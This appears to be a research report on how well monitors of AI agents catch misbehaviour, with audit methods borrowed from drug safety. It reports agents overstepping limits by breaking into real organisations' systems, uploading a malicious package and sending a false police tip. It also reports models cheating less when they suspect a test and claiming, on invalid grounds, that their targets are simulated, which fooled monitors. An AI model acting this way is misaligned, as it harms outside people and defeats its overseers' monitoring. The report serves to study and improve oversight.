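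An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a loophole, so its good behaviour in obvious traps may not extend to everyday work.

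Anthropic's own audits suggest a more gradual change. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

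A model can behave better than usual because it has recognised a test, or worse because it wrongly believes it is in one. During a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor may be unable to check a model's claim that its targets are simulated.

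A developer needs more runs to measure a monitor's recall when the agent rarely cheats. Collecting 300 examples of cheating takes about 880 runs if the agent cheats in 34% of them, but about 4,300 if it cheats in 7%. The examples would also be a biased sample, mainly from runs in which the agent did not recognise the test or did not care. If the agent is more careful in real use than in those runs, measured recall will be too high.

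### What carries over from drug safety

Low prevalence reduces the share of alerts that are correct for AI monitors just as it does for other monitors, because Bayes' rule does not depend on why events are rare. Developers can also rely on a false positive rate measured on their own traffic, since agents in harmless sessions have no misconduct to conceal. They would need to measure it again after replacing the agent, because a new model may behave differently in harmless sessions.

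Random sampling also applies here, and may be even more valuable. An agent can behave differently when it detects a test, but it cannot predict which of its ordinary sessions an auditor will later draw at random. The sample therefore represents what the agent actually did, even if it is good at concealment. Sampling doesn't help if the auditor misses the sabotage in a session, as auditors in the sabotage study often did. An audit also covers only the period it sampled, so a clean result for January gives no information about March if the developer released a new agent in February.

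The advice to put difficult target events into a test set matters more for agents than for case reports. In drug safety, hard examples correct the estimate of a monitor's average performance. An agent, however, may settle on whichever kind of misbehaviour the monitor handles worst, so the developer should pay most attention to the kind with the lowest recall. A developer could take little reassurance from DeepSeek-V3's 99% on safety violations if an agent could do equal harm through something the monitor catches 67% of the time. Hard cases for monitoring agents can also go out of date as soon as a stronger agent appears, unlike hard duplicate reports, which are still hard a year later.

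A recall figure measured on one set of cases does not carry over to another. Barrett and colleagues already found that recall for duplicates depended heavily on the list, but each of their figures describes a fixed collection of reports. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at AISI found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) that one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on the choice of test cases. The exact binomial bound allows only for sampling error, so it cannot account for that range.

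A developer can still report a recall figure, provided they state which agent was tested, the kinds of misbehaviour, how testers produced them and the date. They should also state whether the agent knew about the monitor. The figure is useful for comparing two monitors on the same cases, or for detecting that an older monitor works less well on a newer agent. Using it to estimate how much a deployed monitor misses would require separate evidence that the agent behaves in use as it did in the test.

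## Records of deployed monitors and incidents with AI agents

Companies that monitor their own agents have records from everyday work, not from cases chosen for a test. These records can show how much a monitor reads, how often it raises an alert and how quickly a person responds. They are much weaker evidence about events the monitor missed, which tend to be found by accident or in a later search.

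### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, so the system differed from trusted monitoring, which uses a weaker model. It reads the whole session, including the agent's chain of thought, after the agent has acted. OpenAI says the more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

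The system monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which is meant for rare and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully. If there were at least 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one in 20,000. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. Such a low rate could mean agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses most misbehaviour.

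The absence of top-level alerts is just as hard to interpret. If the monitor catches every case of scheming, then by the rule of three, finding none means the expected number of cases over the five months was at most about three. If it catches one in ten, the expected number could be as high as 30.

OpenAI says the system covers 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups. If the same share applies to sessions, about 20,000 in every 20 million are unmonitored. These sessions are not a random sample, and engineers who build unusual set-ups may well be doing unusual work.

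OpenAI's closest evidence to a recall figure is a comparison with employee reports. Its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. Treating the employee reports as the second catch in the overlap method used to count fish gives an estimated recall of 100%. The strength of that estimate depends on the number of reports. With ten reports and no misses, one could be 95% confident only that recall was at least 74%. With 100 reports, that lower bound would rise to 97%.

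Employees also tend to report what they can see, such as a deleted file or an upload they didn't ask for, and may miss the same subtle security holes that the monitor misses. The red-team sessions could be a better test, because OpenAI can count how many it staged and what share the monitor flagged. That would measure recall on staged misbehaviour, which may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour.

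### The two-stage classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. It originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier makes this decision instead of the user and can block an action before it happens.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system checks an agent's actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits to files inside the user's project. A language model, Sonnet 4.6, judges nearly everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. In the first stage it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it judges the action again in a second stage, where it reasons before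 deciding.

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real dangerous actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

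The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Putting two filters in series usually involves this tradeoff.

With both stages, the classifier is about 200 times as likely to block a dangerous action as a harmless one. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. Human reviewers would find that precision very hard to work with, but here a wrong block usually only makes the agent look for another way to do the job. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

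The 17% miss rate is nine misses in 52 cases. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%, so recall on actions like these could be anywhere from 70% to 92%. The set is small because each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it.

The interval covers only sampling error, not two problems that probably make the measured miss rate too low. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same cases.

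The interval for the synthetic cases is much narrower, from about 4% to 7%, but testers generated those cases, and they cover only one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and Anthropic is right to give this less flattering figure more weight, even though its sample is a twentieth of the size.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried different prompts to correct this but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stronger model might not help much either if the problem is that users give vague instructions.

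### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

Anthropic published more tests before making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused permission requests. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

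In the published counts, auto mode missed 116 commands, and human testers refused only six of them (5%). If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from research on people who search for rare targets. They had less reason to be careful than a developer has, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests.

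Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model that graded them found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because both figures omit harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

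Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier initially missed 12% of them. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

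BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with far worse results. Its tasks placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to similar things it was not. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that overstepped the user's permission, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. Some of the missed actions were of kinds that go ahead without a check, but the classifier also missed 70% of the overstepping actions that did reach it.

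| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, shown also to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions recorded at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Actions just beyond what the user allowed | 142 | 81% |

Chance cannot explain a range this wide. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but most of the variation probably comes from differences between the test cases. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asked for it, while deleting a folder can be dangerous only because the user meant the one next to it. A company deciding whether to rely on auto mode therefore needs to know which kind of action its own agents are more likely to attempt. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

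### Break-ins that a later search uncovered

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, staff found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

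The models were doing hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic runs such tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring because it wants to learn what the model can do unaided. The earliest break-in was in April, about three months before anyone knew. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

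In an alignment assessment published in September, Anthropic reports that its first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. Among them they found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

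Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it shows only that recall is at least 47%, at 95% confidence. The people who designed the search also knew about these four incidents, which makes them easier to find than one they didn't know about. Still, Anthropic's records are unlikely to contain dozens more incidents like these, because the search would have had to miss every one.

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the incidents afterwards to see which would have caught them. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, but Anthropic had built those monitors in response to these incidents. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A set of new monitors that read the chain of thought after the event would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5, probably the most worrying case, because the model had repeatedly written that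 its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. So even a monitor that read that transcript in the spring might not have flagged it.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

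Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, which was 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it nine days later, on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also meant that the police had no chance to notice that something was wrong.

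It is unclear whether a monitor read this run. Anthropic had mostly checked its evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, so the run may have fallen outside the sample. Alternatively, a monitor may have read the transcript and passed it. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A monitor that checked the transcript against those instructions could easily have found nothing to flag.

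Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and other cases. In one kind of case, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal effects and were much less severe than the break-ins. But it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

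### An incident at the AI Security Institute

In a similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28, 2026. This included an attempted attack on people by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which says the attempts failed and caused no harm that the institute knows of.

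*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute's staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. They began an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily, and ended the tests the same day. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The delay between the first action and its discovery was therefore at most about three days, far shorter than at Anthropic.

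The institute promised three changes before it would resume its riskiest tests, including real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that the changes were in place and that most testing could restart. A real-time monitor might have stopped the first run within minutes. But its developers would have had to decide for themselves which actions on the internet it should stop, because the agents had not been told which were off limits, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service Out-Law points out.

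### Four ways for monitoring to fail

These cases involve different failures, and a better classifier would have fixed only some of them. An organisation may have no monitor on the run in question. A monitor may read the run and raise no flag. It may raise a flag that reviewers dismiss or never reach. Or the flag may come after the harm. Adding coverage to the earlier calculation of end-to-end recall gives the share of dangerous events that an organisation stops:

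share stopped = coverage × recall × share of flags acted on × share acted on in time

Suppose monitors cover half of a company's agent runs and have 90% recall, reviewers act on 80% of true flags, and 90% of those responses come in time. The company would then stop 32% of dangerous events. Raising recall to 99% would increase that to 36%, while covering every run at 90% recall would increase it to 65%.

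| Case | Failure | Who discovered the problem | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | No monitor | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three months for the April case, seven for the January case |
| AI Security Institute's test | No real-time monitor | The institute's staff | Three days at most |
| False police tip | No monitor or no flag | Anthropic, in its test logs | 72 days |
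| Flawed training environments at Anthropic | Flag not acted on | Anthropic's automated monitors | No figure given |
| Malicious software package | Late flag | The package site's security system | About an hour |

The clearest example of a dismissed flag comes from training rather than from a deployed agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that look for flaws, such as rewards for cheating, in the simulated tasks on which a model practises. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating these tasks faster than its staff could check them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that imperfect checking of this kind contributed to the incidents it later reported, so the dismissed flags may have helped cause a break-in.

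The late flag occurred in the Mythos 5 incident. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install software. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. The model used passwords from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

OpenAI's internal system takes up to half an hour to bring a serious case to a person, which is too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database with a single command. Auto mode and the live monitors that Anthropic added to its tests after July avoid this delay, but their false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

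Most of the serious incidents here came from gaps in monitoring coverage, partly because companies deliberately switch off safeguards when they test how dangerous a model is, so the riskiest runs had the least monitoring. Anthropic admits that its security work earlier in the year missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Reviewing a sample of transcripts doesn't solve this, because if a company reviews one run in ten, even a perfect monitor will catch only about one in ten isolated incidents.

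### Why incidents give no miss rate

If a monitor read an incident and did not flag it, the monitor's recall is below 100%. A list of such incidents is not enough to estimate recall, because it leaves out the events the monitor caught, and nobody knows how many others the monitor missed.

If a company knows of five events that its monitor missed and 45 that it caught, the miss rate is at least 10%. If the monitor caught only five, the rate is at least 50%. The true rate could be higher in both cases because there may be other misses that nobody has found. Incidents that happened with no monitor running, such as the break-ins at Anthropic, are evidence about coverage and don't belong in this calculation.

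The number of published incidents also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it chooses to publish. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and it found the January case only because it was preparing files for outsiders. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. These counts don't show which company's agents misbehave more often or which company's monitors are better.

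Drug regulators have faced this limitation for decades. A case report can suggest that a medicine causes jaundice, but regulators can't calculate the risk by dividing the number of reports by the number of patients, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. To estimate the risk, researchers use health records, where they can count everyone who took the drug. AI companies can keep a transcript of every session and audit a random sample to estimate how often incidents occur.

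Times to detection are also biased, because they exist only for incidents that someone has detected. The delays above range from an hour to seven months, but their average would not show that a typical incident is discovered within a few months. The average would leave out, for example, a January break-in that is still undiscovered in December, even though it has already lasted longer than any of the delays above.

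## Audit rules and practice in drug safety and in AI companies

To learn how much its monitor misses, an organisation has to search for misses deliberately and repeat the search as the monitor and its data change. A CIOMS report released on December 4, 2025 sets out how drug safety organisations should check their AI systems. AI companies mostly set their own audit terms, although two agreed in late 2026 to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

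### What CIOMS asks for

CIOMS advises organisations to match human oversight to the harm an undetected mistake could do. The risk depends on how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the decision relies on the software. A program that removes suspected duplicates by itself therefore needs more checking than one that shows each pair to a person, even if both use the same classifier. An organisation that wants no human involvement should justify that choice with a risk assessment.

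Organisations should also decide before testing how well the software must perform, taking into account how well people do the same task, and what they will do if it falls short. If a program that sorts reports by seriousness starts to miss serious ones, CIOMS suggests that staff read every report it classes as non-serious until they have found and fixed the cause. If retraining and extra checks don't help or cost too much, the organisation should withdraw the program.

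Test sets should resemble real use, with a wide enough range of drugs, reporters and languages to show where the software does badly. Developers should settle their design choices before they first see the test set. The people who label it should preferably not know which model it will test.

After a change to the software, reviewers should look first at what changed. If a team retrains a coding program to recognise terms for a new vaccine, a random sample of reports may contain hardly any of those terms, so reviewers need a sample chosen to include them. CIOMS also suggests keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and running the software on them after every change. It points to the predetermined change control plan used for medical devices, in which a developer describes in advance its intended changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks.

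An organisation can also run an independent model in parallel with the main one, either once or continuously. CIOMS mentions this only as an option and does not say how different the two models should be. It does say that a language model used to grade output should be a different model from the one that produced the output, and that people usually need to check its grades.

Even software that outperformed people in testing can get worse in use because of drift, a gradual change in the data it receives. CIOMS therefore recommends continued monitoring after launch. An organisation might have people check a large share of the output at first, then less as the software builds up a good record. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, a page about the group that wrote the report, warns against automating only to meet efficiency and financial targets.

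Checking less over time is the advice that transfers worst to AI agents. An agent may notice how closely it is watched, so a good record under heavy review is weaker evidence of how it will behave under light review. A developer that wants to spend less on review could make checks rarer but keep them unpredictable.

### What is binding and what is advice

CIOMS is not a regulator, and its report is not binding. Durand (2025), in *Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, described the report as a broad framework of good practice rather than a detailed technical guide. Durand works at the EMA and presented the draft there after 46 organisations had submitted more than 1,000 comments. The report's authors came from regulators, drug companies and research organisations, but the views in it are their own.

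Existing drug safety rules bind companies whether or not they use AI. A company must still collect, assess and report cases, and it is responsible if its triage program loses a serious report. The European Union's AI Act, which is also law, requires the makers and users of "high-risk" systems to keep logs, use good test data and provide human oversight, among other things. CIOMS expects that companies will have to work out case by case, with legal advice where needed, how the Act classifies each drug safety program.

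In a September 2024 reflection paper, which is not a law, the EMA says that the company holding a medicine's licence must validate its AI, monitor and document its performance, and include the AI in its drug safety system. The agency wants closer scrutiny where AI could affect patients' safety or a regulatory decision. It also says that drug safety may allow a more flexible approach than other uses, for example in software that scores how severe a reported event is. By the end of 2025, the agency was planning further guidance that would cover drug safety.

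In January 2025 the FDA published non-binding draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under its seven proposed steps, a company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's role, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The draft excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, and this could leave out some of the software that processes case reports. Since June 2024 the FDA has also run a programme in which companies can discuss new drug safety technology with the agency.

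### The case for and against a required recall

CIOMS does not set a minimum recall that every system must reach. One argument for a common minimum is that an organisation that sets its own can set it low, even if it must do so before the test and can't change it afterwards. A common minimum would also help a small regulator that buys software and has no staff who can judge the seller's figures.

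One argument against a minimum recall is that some misses do far more harm than others. A minimum low enough for duplicate detection would give no protection against invented drug names, and every duplicate detector in use would fail one strict enough for drug names. Regulators could instead set several minimums. Canada's government already requires its departments to score automated decision systems before using them, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and sorts the systems into four levels of impact. A regulator could set a minimum recall for each level.

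The choice of test set is a harder problem. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's software found 40% of the duplicates on one list and 86% on another, so a developer could pass or fail an 80% minimum depending on the list it used. A required minimum would also give developers a reason to collect easy cases. To prevent this, a regulator would need to keep its own test set, hide it from developers and replace the cases as they went out of date. That is feasible for duplicates but much harder for AI agents, whose test cases can go out of date with each new model.

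A rule for how organisations set their minimum recall would probably do more good than a single minimum for all of them. Each organisation would publish how many misses it considers tolerable, the recall needed to stay within that limit, how it collected its test cases, and the lower confidence bound on the recall it measured. Readers could then object to a lax limit or an easy test set, which they cannot do if the organisation publishes only a percentage.

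### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Drug companies cannot choose whether their regulators may ask about their safety systems, but AI companies largely choose which outsiders examine their monitors and on what terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which several AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

In the same announcement, on October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data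 or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR's first assessment after that announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can still matter. It covers how much AI speeds up the company's research, not monitors. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just a few narrow categories, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that evidence was missing. If an assessment of a monitor were redacted in the same way, the public might learn that an evaluator considered the monitor adequate without learning how many test cases it had missed.

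OpenAI announced its own arrangement on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and includes monitoring systems in what they will evaluate. The terms known so far are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid project and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

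Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. A similar restriction would seriously limit an audit of monitors, because companies often use their newest agents internally before releasing them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

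Outside evaluators have shown that they will criticise a company that gives them access. METR (2026) judged that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But outsiders have only partly measured what monitors miss. Apollo Research measured misses for Claude Code's auto mode, using attacks it had inserted itself. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Such findings help a company decide what to repair but don't provide a miss rate. No outside evaluator appears to have published an estimate of how much real misbehaviour a company's monitors miss in everyday use.

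The new projects could help produce such an estimate. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment, but not its monitors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more relevant project, in which six staff will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether models try to subvert their controls during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders must also examine a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment, which they cannot check from the finished model alone.

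Access alone is not enough if nobody else can repeat the test, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's new role, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI has released many of the tests it uses to measure how easy its models' reasoning is to monitor, with results for several successive models, so outsiders can rerun much of that work. But those tests compare models and do not measure how much the monitor the company has in use misses.

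### A 100-day audit of the million-item stream

An evaluator with employee-like access could run a much fuller audit. Over 100 days, the stream contains 100 million items and 1,000 target events, of which the monitor flags 900. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of those true alerts, as before, the whole system catches 600. The auditor can count those 600 but has to estimate how many events the system missed.

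Someone outside the monitoring team should draw the samples, because a team that audits itself can choose the easy ones. Before the audit begins, the auditor and the developer should agree on what counts as a target event, which results count as a failure, and what the developer will do if the monitor fails. The developer might, for example, remove the agents' access to live systems until the monitor passes a new test.

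The table gives a possible budget, assuming an hour of work costs $60, so reading one item for two minutes costs $2. The number of incidents, the number of model changes and the time needed to write a test case are guesses.

| Part of the audit | Work over 100 days | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Read 10,000 unflagged items | 333 | $20,000 |
| Score band | Read 5,000 items that scored just below the threshold | 167 | $10,000 |
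| Dismissed alerts | Reread 10,000 alerts that reviewers closed | 333 | $20,000 |
| Planted cases | Write 1,000 cases, at two hours each | 2,000 | $120,000 |
| Second monitor | Run it on every item at a tenth of a cent each, and read 10,000 extra flags | 333 | $120,000 |
| Outcomes | Investigate 50 harmful incidents, at ten hours each | 500 | $30,000 |
| Retesting | Write 300 new cases after each of two model changes, at two hours each | 1,200 | $72,000 |

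The audit costs about $390,000 in total, roughly a fifth of the $2 million the company already spends on reviewing alerts over the same period. If a miss costs $100,000, the audit pays for itself once it leads to repairs that prevent four misses. If each item is a long transcript that takes 20 minutes to read, reading costs rise from $70,000 to $700,000.

A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that occurs in three of every 10,000. It could, for example, reveal that agents routinely switch off logging to save time, which nobody had thought to tell the monitor to look for. But it will almost certainly contain none of the 100 target events that the monitor missed, and even if auditors find no target events in the sample, the monitor could have missed nearly 30,000. The sample is still worth keeping because its selection doesn't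 depend on what a monitor rates as suspicious or what testers can imagine.

**Score band.** If 80 of the 100 missed events scored just below the threshold, as in the earlier example, auditors should find about 20 of them. They can then decide whether to lower the threshold. Sending all 20,000 items in the band to reviewers would cost $40,000 and flag 80 more target events, or $500 each, which is worthwhile if a miss costs $100,000. Auditors learn nothing from the band about the 20 missed events with low scores.

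**Dismissed alerts.** Reviewers close about a million alerts in 100 days, including the 300 they should have acted on. If a second reader rereads 10,000 of them without seeing why the first reviewer closed them, that reader should find about three mistakes. Three is too few for a precise estimate, because the number of wrongly dismissed alerts in the full million could still be anywhere from about 60 to 880. But each mistake shows what kind of evidence persuades reviewers to close a true alert. If both readers wrongly accept an agent's explanation for its actions, the mistake stays hidden.

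Each day, testers plant ten invented transcripts of misbehaviour in the stream before it reaches the monitor, so that each case tests both the monitor and the reviewers. The audit's most precise measure of the whole system is the share of the 1,000 planted cases that reviewers act on, which estimates end-to-end recall on similar cases to within about three percentage points.

Testers should send planted cases through every route by which agents' work reaches the monitor. If none of the cases from one department appear in the monitor's records, the monitor does not cover that department. Testers should also divide the cases among, say, ten kinds of misbehaviour and report the kind with the lowest recall. If the monitor catches all 100 cases of a given kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall on similar cases is at least 97%.

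CIOMS proposes a milder version of planting for drug safety, in which staff practise on simulated errors in a training environment. When cases are planted in a live stream, someone must keep a list of them and step in before a reviewer shuts down a real system because of an invented attack. The cases must also stay out of the training data, or the monitor will learn to recognise them. Planting cannot reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the testers did not think of. A strong model that tries to evade the monitor could help write harder cases, but these may still not cover what a future agent would try.

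The **second monitor** should come from a different developer than the main monitor and, if possible, read different evidence. For example, if the main monitor relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning, the second could see only the agent's actions. The auditor sets the second monitor's threshold so that it flags about 100 items a day that the main one passed. If those include 30 of the 100 missed events, readers can find all 30 in the time it takes to read the random sample.

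Events that both monitors miss remain hidden. If the company has to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, it also takes a security risk. It can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, although that model may be weaker.

**Outcomes.** The company collects complaints, security alerts, emergency restorations of lost data and messages from outside victims, and traces each one to the session that caused it. Investigators record whether a monitor checked the session, whether the monitor flagged it, and what the reviewer did. This can uncover dangerous items that both monitors passed and that an expert reader would have thought harmless, but it is slow. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins, so companies should keep transcripts for well over a year and correct old estimates of recall when late incidents turn up. Following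 outcomes will not reveal a hidden security hole that nobody has used, or damage that nobody connects with an agent.

The auditor can combine these results into one estimate. Suppose the system caught 600 target events, and the samples suggest another 300 wrongly dismissed alerts and 80 misses just below the threshold. The system then caught 600 of at least 980 target events, or at most 61%. Including events revealed only by the second monitor or a later incident would lower that figure, as long as the auditor counts each event once. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can therefore only be too high, so the auditor should publish it as an upper limit.

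**Retesting.** The developer repeats part of the audit whenever it replaces the agent or the monitor, or makes a large change to either one's instructions or tools. Rerunning the old planted cases takes little work and shows whether a new monitor has lost an ability that the old one had. It shows almost nothing about a new agent, because the old transcripts contain nothing that agent did, so testers have the new agent attempt each kind of misbehaviour and collect 300 fresh cases. They pay extra attention to anything it can do that the old agent could not.

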